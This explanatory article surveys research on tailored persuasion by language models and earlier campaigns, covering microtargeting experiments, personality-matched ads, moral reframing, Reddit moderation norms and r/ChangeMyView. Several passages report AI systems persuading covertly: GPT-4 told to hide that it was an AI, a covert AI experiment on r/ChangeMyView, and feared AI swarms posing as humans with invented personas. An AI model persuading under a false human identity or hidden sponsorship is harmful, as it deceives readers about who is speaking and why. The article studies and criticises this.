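# How AI persuasion adapts to communities, topics and conversations

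## What does it mean for AI persuasion to adapt to its context?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. Most current research studies persuasion by language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write replies to the text they receive. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) adopts a definition of persuasion as communication intended to shift beliefs, opinions or attitudes. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) add that the audience must be able, at least in theory, to resist, which distinguishes persuasion from coercion. Their definition covers both honest argument and manipulation, which works by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

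A persuader adapts to context when the message depends on who will read it and where. This is called tailoring, and it can involve changing a message's reasons, wording, tone or apparent source to suit its audience. Canvassers and salespeople have always tailored what they say to one person at a time, and a language model removes most of the labour. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which a web application passed participants' survey answers to GPT-4, which wrote an argument for each person in real time.

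Several narrower terms overlap. Personalization means tailoring messages to what a persuader knows or infers about one individual. Microtargeting means using data to pick out individuals or narrow groups and sending them different messages. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good* applies the term both to campaigns that use a person's address or phone number and to campaigns aimed at everyone who shares a religion or a postcode. Community alignment means tailoring messages to the style and norms of a group, such as one online forum, without a particular reader in mind.

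Researchers do not use terms for adapting messages consistently. *A Multimedia Interactive Education System for Prostate Cancer Patients* describes a convention among some writers on health communication, who use "targeted" for messages to a subgroup and "tailored" for messages to one person. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) use "adaptation" for fitting a reply to a community or conversation and "personalization" for fitting it to a user. Whichever term a study uses, it helps to ask what information the persuader had.

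### Four layers of context

That information comes in four layers: the reader, the community, the topic and the thread so far.

A persuader may know a reader's age, job, party, some past comments or an opinion stated a minute ago. Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 between one and nine such facts from a list of ten. Cima and colleagues had a model reply to toxic Reddit comments and gave it ten of the commenter's earlier posts. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot heart-rate and pupil measurements from its human opponent's headset. Knowledge of the reader mostly affects which reasons the persuader chooses and where the argument starts, since someone who already accepts the goal doesn't need to be persuaded of it. It can also affect tone.

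A community has norms, which are written or unwritten expectations about what members may say and how. Norms affect the length, vocabulary and manner of a message, as well as what counts as evidence. For example, members of one forum may expect links to studies, while members of another expect personal experience. Norms also affect who a speaker claims to be, because a group may listen more readily to someone who appears to belong. Where the rules forbid campaigning, they affect whether to speak at all. A model can learn norms from instructions or from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a chosen set of examples. Cima and colleagues fine-tuned some versions of their model on about 7,500 pairs of comments and replies from five political forums on Reddit.

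The topic limits which reasons a persuader can give and how far opinion can move. In Hackenburg and Margetts's study, none of GPT-4's messages about renewable energy had a detectable effect, perhaps because support was already very high. But a message about sanctions against China, written without any information about the reader, raised support by almost 12 percentage points. A persuader who knows the topic can decide what kind of evidence to use and whether to try at all.

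The thread is what the participants have said so far. A persuader who reads it can answer the latest objection, drop a reason that has already failed, keep a reply short, wait for a better moment or leave. But some language that seems to respond to the thread is only habit. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, had three older language models answer posts from a Reddit debating forum. Nearly every reply expressed trust in the poster, often in the words of the paper's title. Trust expressed this uniformly is not adapted to the particular post, though the replies also tended to mirror each post's intent.

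### One cycle lane, three audiences

Suppose a town council proposes a protected cycle lane along Station Road. The lane would run for 1.5 kilometres, remove 20 of the street's 90 parking spaces and come up for review after a year. A resident who supports the plan asks a language model to help her write to three local groups, and she posts the results under her own name.

| | Cycling forum | Small-business group | Local-history group |
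|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason | It closes the gap in the route to the station | It could bring more passing customers | It would calm the traffic outside the old market hall |
| Evidence | Lane width, junction design, collision records | Takings on similar streets before and after a lane | Photographs and maps of the street before cars filled it |
| Tone and length | Short and technical | Plain, with the costs first | Longer, with room for anecdote |
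| Objection to answer | Paint alone protects nobody | Customers will have nowhere to park | New kerbs and signs will spoil the street |

The lane, the lost spaces, the review, and the resident's name and opinion are the same in every post. A shopkeeper who read the post in the cycling forum would find a different emphasis from the one in her own group, but nothing that contradicted it.

Once people start to answer, the thread and the individual reader also matter. If the business group has already spent forty comments on deliveries, the useful reply is two sentences about loading bays. If one member says that he drives his mother to the pharmacy because she cannot walk far, the resident can tell him where the disabled bays will be. If the history group bars campaigning, the resident may do best to ask a moderator first, or to post nothing.

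### Acceptance, changed opinions and concealment

When people call such a post successful, they may mean that the community accepted it, so moderators left it up and members answered it or voted for it. They may mean that it changed readers' opinions about the lane. Or, if the writer had something to hide, they may mean that nobody noticed that a machine wrote the post, or who arranged for it to appear.

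Any of these can happen without the others. Votes often come from people who already agreed, so a popular post may change no minds. A post that draws angry replies may still persuade some people who read it without responding.

AI-written messages can persuade people even when they know an AI wrote them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message supporting one of four policies. They were randomly assigned to be told that an expert AI model wrote it, to be told that a human policy expert did, or to see no label. Support rose by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference. The researchers deliberately chose little-discussed policies, on which opinions are weakly held. They also suggest that readers might penalise a known AI author more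 heavily if the message sounded human and personal, as a covert forum post would.

Seeming human does not make a message convincing. Cima and colleagues asked several thousand crowdworkers to rate replies to toxic comments. Two versions of the model that the team had fine-tuned partly on Reddit conversation seemed more human than the original model, but raters found their replies less relevant, less truthful and less likely to persuade. This is weak evidence against community style itself, because the tuned replies were also only about a third as long, and most no longer asked the commenter to behave differently. Cima and colleagues attribute this last change mainly to another dataset in the training mix.

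*Can AI Change Your View* (2025) reports similar evidence from a covert field experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users award a mark called a delta to comments that changed their view. Replies in the forum's own style earned deltas about half as often as generic ones, although no user voiced a suspicion that AI had written any of the replies. Tailoring can even make AI authorship slightly easier to detect. In the Hackenburg and Margetts experiment, participants who read GPT-4's tailored messages were 3 percentage points more likely to identify the author as an AI than those who read untailored ones.

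### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

To find out whether a message changed opinions, researchers usually run a randomized comparison. They assign people by chance to read the message or to read nothing, and then ask everyone the same questions about the issue, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Because chance decided who read what, the groups should be alike on average in everything except the message. The persuasive effect is then

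*average opinion among those who read the message − average opinion in the comparison group*

and its unit is the percentage point. If readers average 55 and the comparison group averages 50, the effect is 5 points. Everyone may have moved by 5, or one reader in ten by 50; the average does not distinguish the two.

A comparison with silence is the wrong test of tailoring, because it credits the tailoring with everything that a competent argument would have achieved anyway. The right comparison is with a generic message, one that someone has written to persuade on the same issue without information about the audience:

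*gain from tailoring = effect of the tailored message − effect of the generic message*

Hackenburg and Margetts designed their experiment around this difference. They divided 8,587 people in the United States into four groups. One group read nothing, and the other three each read one type of message from GPT-4, about 200 words long. The message was either generic, tailored to the reader's real attributes, or mismatched, meaning tailored to attributes the reader did not have. The effects below are in percentage points, relative to the group that read nothing.

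| Message | Average over four issues | Support for NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 6.20 | 8.37 |
| Tailored | 4.83 | 5.62 |
| Mismatched | 3.12 | 0.96 |

The generic messages did at least as well as the tailored ones, so the tailored messages' effect of 4.83 points doesn't show that microtargeting helped. The generic messages' 1.37-point advantage is small enough to be chance. The NATO figures show why tailored messages should be compared with generic ones and not only with mismatched ones. On that issue, the tailored message was 4.66 points more persuasive than the mismatched message but 2.75 points less persuasive than the generic one, so a comparison with the mismatched message alone would have made tailoring look effective.

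*Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance* argues that studies commonly confuse the benefit of a well-matched message with the harm of a mismatched one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested charity appeals and found that wrongly personalized messages did worse than generic ones in both of its studies, while correctly personalized messages beat generic ones in only one.

The 2023 GPT-4 result came from a single model writing single messages, so it does not settle what newer systems can do in conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, with 19 models and 76,977 British adults. In these, personalization did increase persuasion, by 0.43 percentage points on average. A small study could easily miss an effect of that size, and it is easy to exaggerate the effect when personalized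 persuasion is compared only with no persuasion at all.

Many studies instead measure how persuasive a message seems. In the study by Dönmez and Falenska, crowdworkers judged the AI-written reply more likely to change the poster's view than a human reply that had actually changed it in 83% of cases. The posters never saw the AI's replies, so the figure measures only which reply the crowdworkers expected to be more persuasive.

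Wei and colleagues measured both how persuasive people found a chatbot and how far their opinions moved. Their 24 participants each held four conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions, and in two of the four the chatbot received their body signals. Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the sensing chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. After they learned of it, the advantage shrank to 0.33 points. Opinions shifted an extra 0.57 points towards the chatbot's side in the sensing conversations, and the researchers found no evidence that disclosure altered this. The sample is small, and disclosure always came halfway through, so its apparent effect may be partly due to fatigue or familiarity. The sensing chatbot also had extra instructions to infer the person's state and choose a tone, which may explain some of the difference between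 the chatbots.

Outside the laboratory, researchers often have to judge a message's effect by how people behave. Tailored messages can do worse than generic ones there too. Cima and colleagues describe another team's field experiment in which AI replies tailored to particular hateful posts increased toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posting.

### When tailoring becomes deception

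El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in personalization itself. Someone with a history of burnout deserves to hear the reasons for taking a break that apply to them, and a persuader can even have a responsibility to fit sound arguments to the listener. But a persuader can also use knowledge of the listener to manipulate them, for example by frightening someone who is prone to anxiety. El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as harmful regardless of its outcome, because it hides the persuader's real motives from the person who has to decide.

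The posts about Station Road could cross that line without any change of style. If the model wrote as a café owner with twenty years on the street, shopkeepers would give weight to experience that nobody had. An invented identity like this, with a biography and a manner of writing, is called a persona. If a contractor hoping to build the lane had secretly paid for the posts, readers would misjudge why they were seeing them, even if every fact in them were true. And if the business group read that all 90 parking spaces would stay while the cyclists read that the parking was going, at least one group would be judging a plan that did not exist.

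Omissions are harder to judge. A post to the history group can probably leave out the parking figures, but a post to the business group that highlighted the extra customers and omitted the 20 lost spaces would mislead readers even if every sentence in it were true.

People also disagree about whether a sender may hide the tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts instructed GPT-4 to conceal both that it was an AI and that it was using the reader's data, partly because voters disapprove of microtargeting and real campaigns have tried to keep it covert. They told participants the truth afterwards. An influence operation, an organised attempt to sway opinion that hides who is behind it, does not debrief the people it targets. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of cooperating AI agents that would mimic human social behaviour. Members of one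 group seldom see what the same sender has told another, so two contradictory promises about Station Road could go unnoticed for weeks.

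## What had research on tailored messages found before language models?

Campaigners tailored their messages long before computers could help them. When Harry Truman campaigned by train in 1948, he sent observers ahead to each stop to find out what worried people there (Druckman, 2023, *Persuasive Political Targeting*). In the 1950s, "functional" theorists in psychology proposed that an attitude serves some purpose for the person who holds it, such as expressing a value or fitting in with friends, and that a persuader must address that purpose to change the attitude. Most research on matching messages to motives grew out of this idea, according to *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022). The research shows that matching can help, but how much it helps depends heavily on what the sender would otherwise have sent.

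### When does targeting pay?

A sender with several messages can send everyone the same one or choose a message for each group. Let t(k,x) be the persuasive effect of message k on group x, in percentage points, and let w(x) be that group's share of the audience. Then

*gain from targeting = Σₓ w(x) · maxₖ t(k,x) − maxₖ Σₓ w(x) · t(k,x)*

The term before the minus sign is the average effect when each group gets its own best message. The term after it is the average effect of the best single message. This is a demanding comparison because the targeted messages have to beat the strongest generic message the sender has.

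Suppose there are two messages and two groups of equal size.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Message B | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Each group's best message | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

Sending everybody the same message moves people by an average of 3.5 points, whichever message it is. Perfect targeting raises the average to 4.5, a gain of 1 point. But senders have to guess who belongs to which group. If they guess correctly 80% of the time, group 1 moves by 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 points and group 2 by 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6. The average is then 4.1, so the errors remove 40% of the gain. At 50% accuracy the gain disappears, and below that targeting does worse than sending everybody the same message.

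Now suppose that message B moved the groups by 5 and 9 points. The groups would differ more than before, but targeting would gain nothing because B would be the best message for both. Targeting helps only when different groups respond best to different messages, not merely when some people are easier to persuade than others.

Senders also have to find out t(k,x), and campaigns increasingly run experiments to do so. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 advertisements.

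### Personality-matched advertisements on Facebook

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested targeting on people who were browsing Facebook. Advertisers could select Facebook users by what they had "liked" but not by personality, so the researchers used a database of millions of users' Likes and personality test scores to find which Likes went with which traits. For example, liking "Stargate" or "Computers" was associated with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion.

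For a British beauty retailer, researchers wrote some advertisements for introverts and others for extraverts, and showed both kinds to both audiences. The campaign reached 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. People who saw an advertisement that matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as people who saw a mismatched one, but were no more likely to click.

That ratio compares matched with mismatched advertisements. The study's counts also allow a comparison between matched advertisements and the best single advertisement. The figures below are purchases per 100,000 people reached, and the averages weight the two audiences equally.

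| | Introverted audience | Extraverted audience | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements for introverts | 15.9 | 11.4 | 13.6 |
| Advertisements for extraverts | 8.1 | 14.4 | 11.3 |
| Matched advertisements | 15.9 | 14.4 | 15.1 |

If the retailer had shown everyone the advertisements for introverts, it could have expected 13.6 purchases per 100,000 people. Matching raised this to 15.1, a gain of 11%.

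In a campaign for a crossword app, Matz and colleagues matched advertisements to openness, the degree to which people prefer novelty to convention. Matched advertisements led to 1.31 times as many installations per person reached as mismatched ones. But the advertisement for people low in openness did far better among those people (0.96% installed the app, against 0.41% for the other advertisement) and no worse among people high in openness (0.53% against 0.48%), so the company could have shown it to everybody without losing installations.

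The third campaign advertised a puzzle game to a single, mostly introverted audience. The company's usual advertisement promised "Intense action", while the researchers' version offered a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day. Of the people reached, 0.32% installed the game with the usual advertisement and 0.37% with the researchers' version. The campaign had no comparison group of extraverts, so the calmer wording may have done better partly because it works better on people in general, though Matz and colleagues report a further analysis suggesting that this was not the whole explanation.

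Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected that people had not been randomly assigned to advertisements. Facebook's software looks for the people most likely to respond to each one. The extraverts who saw the extraverted advertisements may therefore have differed from the extraverts who saw the others, and this, rather than the wording, could explain the difference in purchases. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such software can threaten the validity of field studies, but argued that it was unlikely to explain their pattern of results.

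Later work has made the general concern more serious. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) describes simulations and a real campaign in which a platform's own test showed different advertisements to different kinds of people. Advertisers can still use such tests to learn which version will do better on the same platform with the same settings, but the tests cannot show that the wording caused the difference, as a claim about persuasion requires. Even a flawless version of the 2017 study would have measured clicks, purchases and installations, which are quite different from political opinions.

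### How much do voters differ?

Targeting depends on differences in how well advertisements work, and in political advertising those differences look small. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran the same experiment in 29 separate weeks of the 2016 American presidential campaign. Each time, a representative sample watched either current campaign advertisements or an advertisement for car insurance. The study included 34,000 people and 59 experiments on 49 advertisements.

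The average advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on voting intention was small enough to be chance. The standard deviation of the true effects across experiments was about 0.07 scale points for opinion and 2 percentage points for voting intention. Effects were similar among Democrats, Republicans and independents, and in battleground states and elsewhere. The one sign of matching was that Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic advertisements than to pro-Republican ones, but Republicans showed no such pattern. Coppock and colleagues concluded that campaigns should think carefully before paying for expensive targeting.

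Druckman warns against reading results like these as proof that matching fails. The advertisements were made for a general audience, so there was little reason to expect different people to respond differently. Researchers in this area have also mostly compared people by demographics and party. Coppock and colleagues list personality and moral values among the traits they did not measure. The formula gives another reason for caution, since two groups can respond equally on average and still respond best to different messages.

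Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) directly measured the gain from targeting, as MIT News describes in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. First, more than 23,000 people either watched one of many video advertisements or received only basic facts about a policy. The policies were universal basic income and an immigration bill, the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021. The researchers used a machine-learning model to predict from the results which advertisement would work best on whom. Then they randomly assigned over 5,000 other people to see the advertisement predicted to work best on them, the one that had done best overall, one picked at random, or none.

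The targeted advertisements were about 70% more persuasive than the best single one. If the best single advertisement moved opinion by 3 points, targeting would move it by about 5. This is good evidence that targeting can work, and the best single advertisement is the right comparison. But the model did just as well with one personal characteristic, such as party, as with up to four. One possible reason is a shortage of data. Druckman puts the number of messages at 26, which leaves at most about 900 people per message, and far fewer once the model divides them by party, age and moral values. Dividing people more finely can raise the best possible result, but it also makes each of the model's guesses less reliable.

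Testing the messages also seems to have mattered about as much as targeting them. Druckman reports that the targeted advertisements had roughly three times the effect of an arbitrarily chosen one. Together, the two ratios imply that finding the best advertisement and showing it to everybody had about three-quarters more effect than choosing one arbitrarily. The benefit of targeting varied considerably between the two policies. In a further experiment, with advertisements about several issues at once, targeting did no better than the best single message.

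### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was a British consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. According to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, its chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted the firm's supposed success at swaying voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. Its method was to infer people's personalities from their online behaviour and personal data, then write messages to suit them.

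The firm did use personal data from millions of Facebook users to craft political advertisements. It closed in 2018 after several countries began investigations, and a British parliamentary committee described targeting that plays on people's fears and prejudices as more invasive than obvious falsehood. None of this shows that the advertisements changed votes. Matz and colleagues, whose own experiments used advertisements for cosmetics and games, mention press reports that a 2016 presidential campaign used psychological profiles to keep people from voting, but they say it is uncertain whether those reports are true.

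There are also practical reasons to doubt the firm's claims. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that an online seller can keep improving its targeting because it learns who bought its goods, whereas a campaign has trouble finding out what voters think or how they voted. *Data campaigning* argues that data have helped campaigns much more with getting out the vote and raising donations than with changing minds.

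### Moral reframing

Moral reframing means arguing for a position in terms of the values of people who tend to oppose it. The theory starts from evidence that liberals focus on care and fairness, while conservatives often attend to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Advocates who appeal mostly to their own values leave out the reasons most likely to move their opponents.

Environmental campaigners often talk about harm. When Feinberg and Willer (2013) instead presented environmental problems as a matter of purity and sanctity, conservatives, who typically oppose environmental legislation, became more supportive of it. Druckman's review describes a related study by Campbell and Kay (2014), which changed only the proposed remedy for climate change. Republicans expressed more certainty that humans cause climate change when the message mentioned profits from green technology than when it emphasised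 regulation.

Severson and Coleman (2015) gave conservatives either a religious or an economic argument for climate policy, but neither increased their support. Walker and colleagues (2020) tailored messages about Brexit to people who opposed it. Matching the messages to people's personalities had almost no effect, while matching them to people's values had some success with loyalty and less with fairness. So a sender can't assume that an argument based on a conservative-sounding value will persuade every conservative. More recent studies, such as *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, use language models to test customised arguments.

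### The average over 702 experiments

Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues combined 702 experiments, with 206,482 participants, on matching messages to people's motives. The average correlation between receiving a matched message and being persuaded was r = 0.20, which means that people who received a matched message were, on average, roughly 0.4 standard deviations more persuaded than people who did not. Earlier reviews of other kinds of matching, mostly to demographics or to beliefs unconnected with values, usually found correlations below 0.10.

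An effect of 0.20 is much larger than political research would suggest. Part of the explanation is that matching worked best when the comparison message conflicted with people's motives, so the average includes some of the harm done by mismatched messages. In experiments on American adults, *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance* found that politically mismatched messages did more harm than matched ones did good.

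Matching a message to a motive also worked better when researchers created the motive than when they measured one that people already had. In a study of Republicans and climate change, Bayes and colleagues (2020) encouraged some participants to aim for accuracy, some to affirm their party identity and some to act on their values. Those encouraged to be accurate responded best to a report of scientific consensus, and those encouraged to act on their values responded best to a message about the sanctity of nature. Campaigns can rarely create their audience's motives this way and usually have to infer them from incomplete data.

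Selective publication may also exaggerate how much tailoring matters. Coppock and colleagues point out that if only their statistically significant estimates had been published, readers would have seen four, one positive and three negative. Readers might then have built theories about what made those advertisements special, when most of the variation was chance.

### Why might a matched message persuade?

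One explanation for tailoring's effect is that it makes a message more relevant to the reader. People pay more attention to a message about something they care about, and they are more likely to accept a good argument when they think harder about it. Zarouali and colleagues (2022) found some support for this when they sent extraverts enthusiastic political advertisements. The extraverts thought more about the message and became more favourable to the party. But readers who think harder also notice weak arguments, so relevance should help only when the reasons are good.

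A tailored message could also persuade with less thought from the reader, by being easier to process. Someone who already thinks about politics in terms of loyalty can easily follow an argument about loyalty, and may take that ease as a sign that the argument is right. If so, wording can make a message more persuasive even when the reasons stay the same.

People may also trust a source who resembles them. Kuklinski and Hurley (1994) found that Black participants followed the advice of Black speakers even when the speakers' ideology conflicted with their own. Chu and colleagues (2021) found that unvaccinated American Christians became more willing to be vaccinated against COVID-19 after Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, encouraged them and spoke of his own Christian faith. Party can be an even stronger cue. When Danish parties abruptly reversed their positions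 on two welfare issues, Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021) found that their supporters' opinions moved about 15 percentage points in the same direction and the change lasted at least several months.

This party-cue effect is many times that of a typical campaign advertisement, although a party's endorsement gives people information that a stranger's similarity to them does not. The effect of party cues also varies by issue, ranging from 1% to 15% across 34 policy questions in Tappin (2022).

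### How can tailoring backfire?

A tailored message may reach people it was not meant for. Hersh and Schaffner (2013) tested political appeals to groups such as Latinos and born-again Christians. Within a party, the appeals had little effect on the intended group but put off people outside it. Flores and Coppock (2018) found that candidates' advertisements in Spanish won support from bilingual voters but lost it among people who spoke only English.

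The net effect of an appeal to one group depends on how many outsiders see it. Suppose an appeal raises support by 5 points in a group that makes up a fifth of the electorate, and lowers it by 2 points among any outsiders who see it. Average support rises by 1 point if no outsiders see the appeal, but by only 0.2 points if half of them do. The advertisements that Tappin and colleagues tested carry less of this risk, since a message can suit one group without mentioning it.

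Tailoring can also add a reason that people reject. Peterson and Simonovits (2017) had a candidate justify a tax policy by appealing to fairness. People who already shared the candidate's position hardly became more supportive, and those who disagreed became less supportive, so the candidate would have lost less support by stating the position alone.

*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* tested pop-up warnings about tailoring, which appeared when a political message matched a person's personality suspiciously well. The matched messages kept their persuasive advantage despite the warnings.

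## How do a community's norms decide which arguments are heard?

To have a chance of persuading people in an online forum, an argument first has to meet the community's norms, because moderators can delete a comment and members can vote it down until few people see it. Much of the research on these norms is based on Reddit, which has a vast number of separate forums, each with its own moderators.

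### Written rules and unwritten norms

Forums write down some of their norms as rules. According to *MoMoE* (2025), r/science removes personal anecdotes from non-professionals, r/AskHistorians bars speculation, and r/ChangeMyView requires direct replies to a post to disagree with it. Other norms exist only in what members and moderators tolerate, and newcomers learn them by reading threads, watching the votes and having their own comments removed. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) describes a rule as a formalised norm and a norm as an informal rule, with no firm boundary between them.

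*Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance* (Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues) surveyed 100,000 forums and found that about half had no written rules. Forums have since become more formal. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg, 2026) used archived pages to trace the rules of 2,281 forums from 2011 to 2023. Forums added rules easily and rarely dropped them, and new forums increasingly started with a ready-made set. Growing forums adopted more rules whether or not similar forums did.

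Moderators who ran several forums carried rules between them, and forums on similar topics copied each other's rules about content, though not about behaviour. But forums that shared many users tended to adopt different rules, so a persuader can't assume that a post accepted in one forum will be accepted in another with many of the same members.

Psychologists also distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people in a group usually do, from injunctive norms, which are what they approve of. The two can conflict. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025) quotes the rule "The downvote button is NOT a disagree button", which suggests that some members do use it to disagree. A persuader who copies what members most often write will also copy habits that members disapprove of.

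Votes give some indication of what members approve of. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), a study of online health communities, used the ten posts in each community whose replies had the widest spread of scores. Three people compared the popular replies with the unpopular ones, looking at the language, the kind of advice and the formatting, to work out what each community seemed to prefer. One of the communities, r/suboxone, already had a written rule encouraging people to disclose their use of AI.

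### What do moderators remove?

Chandrasekharan and colleagues inferred norms from what moderators deleted. Between May 2016 and March 2017, they saved Reddit comments as they appeared and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. They discarded automated notices and replies to removed comments, since moderators often delete a whole branch at once. This left 2.8 million removed comments from the 100 English-language forums with the most removals.

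The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of the 100 forums to predict whether its moderators would remove a given comment. They then ran every removed comment through all 100 classifiers, as if somebody had posted it in every forum, and grouped the forums whose classifiers agreed. Sorting the comments by subject would mostly have shown what each forum talks about, because an offensive comment in a basketball forum is still about basketball. Within each group, software sorted the comments into topics, and three people read examples from each topic and named the norm that the comments had broken.

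| Where moderators enforced the norm | Norms found | Examples of what they removed |
|---|---|---|
| Almost everywhere | 8 | Personal attacks, racist or homophobic abuse, insults to moderators |
| In some groups of forums | 21 | Jokes, personal anecdotes, comments that only say thanks |
| In a single forum | 15 | School-level science theories on r/askscience |

The norms shared by groups of forums matter most to a persuader because they concern ordinary ways of arguing. One group of 22 forums, including r/science, r/AskHistorians and r/ChangeMyView, removed jokes, small talk and bare personal reactions. Another group of 43, including r/politics and r/nba, removed some comments that hedged heavily, criticised other members' opinions or used Wikipedia to support an argument.

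The evidence for any one of these norms is fairly weak. The classifiers' average F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed removals, was 71%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The three readers saw comments without the surrounding thread and could not agree on a norm for 32 of the 100 topics. Moderators may also have removed some heavily hedged comments for being part of a quarrel rather than for the hedging.

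A comment that stays up may still have broken a norm. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimated that moderators removed only one in twenty comments that broke norms against anti-social behaviour in 2016, and one in ten in 2020.

Even forums with the same rule enforce it differently. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 2016–17 removals and scored words and phrases from 0 to 1 by how strongly they pointed to removal in each forum. One common swear phrase scored 0.93 in r/history but only 0.51 in r/politics. The word "Russian" scored 0.96 in r/politics, where members used it to accuse each other of being spies.

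Kim and colleagues also tested how much a forum's written rules help predict its moderators' decisions. They asked ChatGPT to predict removals in 97 forums, giving it either the forum's name alone or the name and official rules. They compared its predictions with those of a smaller model they had trained on each forum's past removals. The table shows F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| | Average over 97 forums | r/fantasyfootball |
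|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with the forum's name | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| ChatGPT with the name and rules | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Smaller model trained on past removals | 0.81 | 0.82 |

On average, the rules did not help. Kim and colleagues say this is because most violations are things like hate speech and spam, which ChatGPT already recognised, and because the more specific rules often don't show how moderators apply them. Some forums may also have changed their rules after 2017. Still, the trained model's large lead suggests that examples of a forum's decisions contain a good deal of information that its rules leave out, which is one reason to train a language model on a community's own text.

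### How do members come to sound alike?

People who talk to each other grow more alike in word choice, grammar and even the sound of their speech, which linguists call language accommodation. *Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception* (2016) reviews evidence that this also happens on social media, and that people who join several forums take up the language of each. It is therefore normal for people to change their style between audiences.

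Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2013) followed this process on two beer-review websites, using every post from over ten years. *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a short account of the study, gives the example of a beer's smell, which some reviewers called "aroma" and others shortened to "S". New members' language differed from the community's at first, but they gradually learned its vocabulary. For a while they were quick to adopt new expressions and coined some themselves. Then, typically about a third of the way through their time on the site, their language stopped changing while the community's continued to change. This happened whether they stayed for one year or ten.

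A forum has no single style for an outsider to copy. Its long-time members may write in the style of several years ago, so a persuader who learns from old threads will sound like them and not like recent arrivals. Strangers also find it hard to imitate some of the habits of long-time members convincingly. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015) describes a study of a breast cancer forum in which long-time members used the forum's jargon, wrote very informally and showed familiarity with one another.

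Members may also sound alike because a community attracts people who already write that way. *Effects of Algorithmic Visibility on Conspiracy Communities* (2025) tracked newcomers to a Reddit conspiracy forum around the arrest and death of Jeffrey Epstein. Those who joined around the time of his arrest and posted about him were soon writing more like core members than other newcomers were. People who joined after his death did not close the gap within five months, though the differences were modest. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) attributes the growth of distinct vocabularies in communities of AI agents to the communities attracting and keeping agents with compatible language, not to individual agents changing how they write.

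### How r/ChangeMyView works

r/ChangeMyView began in January 2013 as a place for people to have their opinions challenged, and had over 3 million users by March 2023, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023). A user posts an opinion, explains the reasoning behind it in at least 500 characters, and accepts that it may be wrong. The opinion may be offensive, as *Venire* (2024) notes, provided the poster is open to changing it. Anyone with a Reddit account can reply.

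The forum had five rules for posts and five for comments when The Next Web (2019) interviewed one of its moderators. Direct replies must challenge some part of the poster's view or ask a clarifying question, so replies that only agree are against the rules. Users may not accuse each other of arguing in bad faith, and posters must engage with the people who challenge them.

To award a delta, a poster replies with the symbol Δ or the text "!delta" and explains how and why their view changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and keeps a public leaderboard. Deltas are rare. *ARGUS* (2026) uses cleaned data from 2013 to 2015, in which posters and other users awarded 11,643 deltas among 1,017,724 comments, or about one for every 87 comments.

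A delta is good evidence of persuasion because it comes from the person whose opinion was being challenged and identifies the comment that changed it. But it doesn't show how far the opinion moved or whether the change lasted, and it doesn't measure the effect on the many people who read a thread without posting. People who ask strangers to change their minds are also probably easier to persuade than most.

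### Which replies earned deltas?

Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, analysed over 20,000 discussions from the forum's first two and a half years. In posts that drew at least ten challengers, the first two to reply were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. This also held for people replying on the forum for the first time, so the advantage wasn't just due to experienced debaters replying sooner. Challengers who had a few exchanges with the poster succeeded more often than those who replied only once, but none of the 129 who replied six or more times earned a delta.

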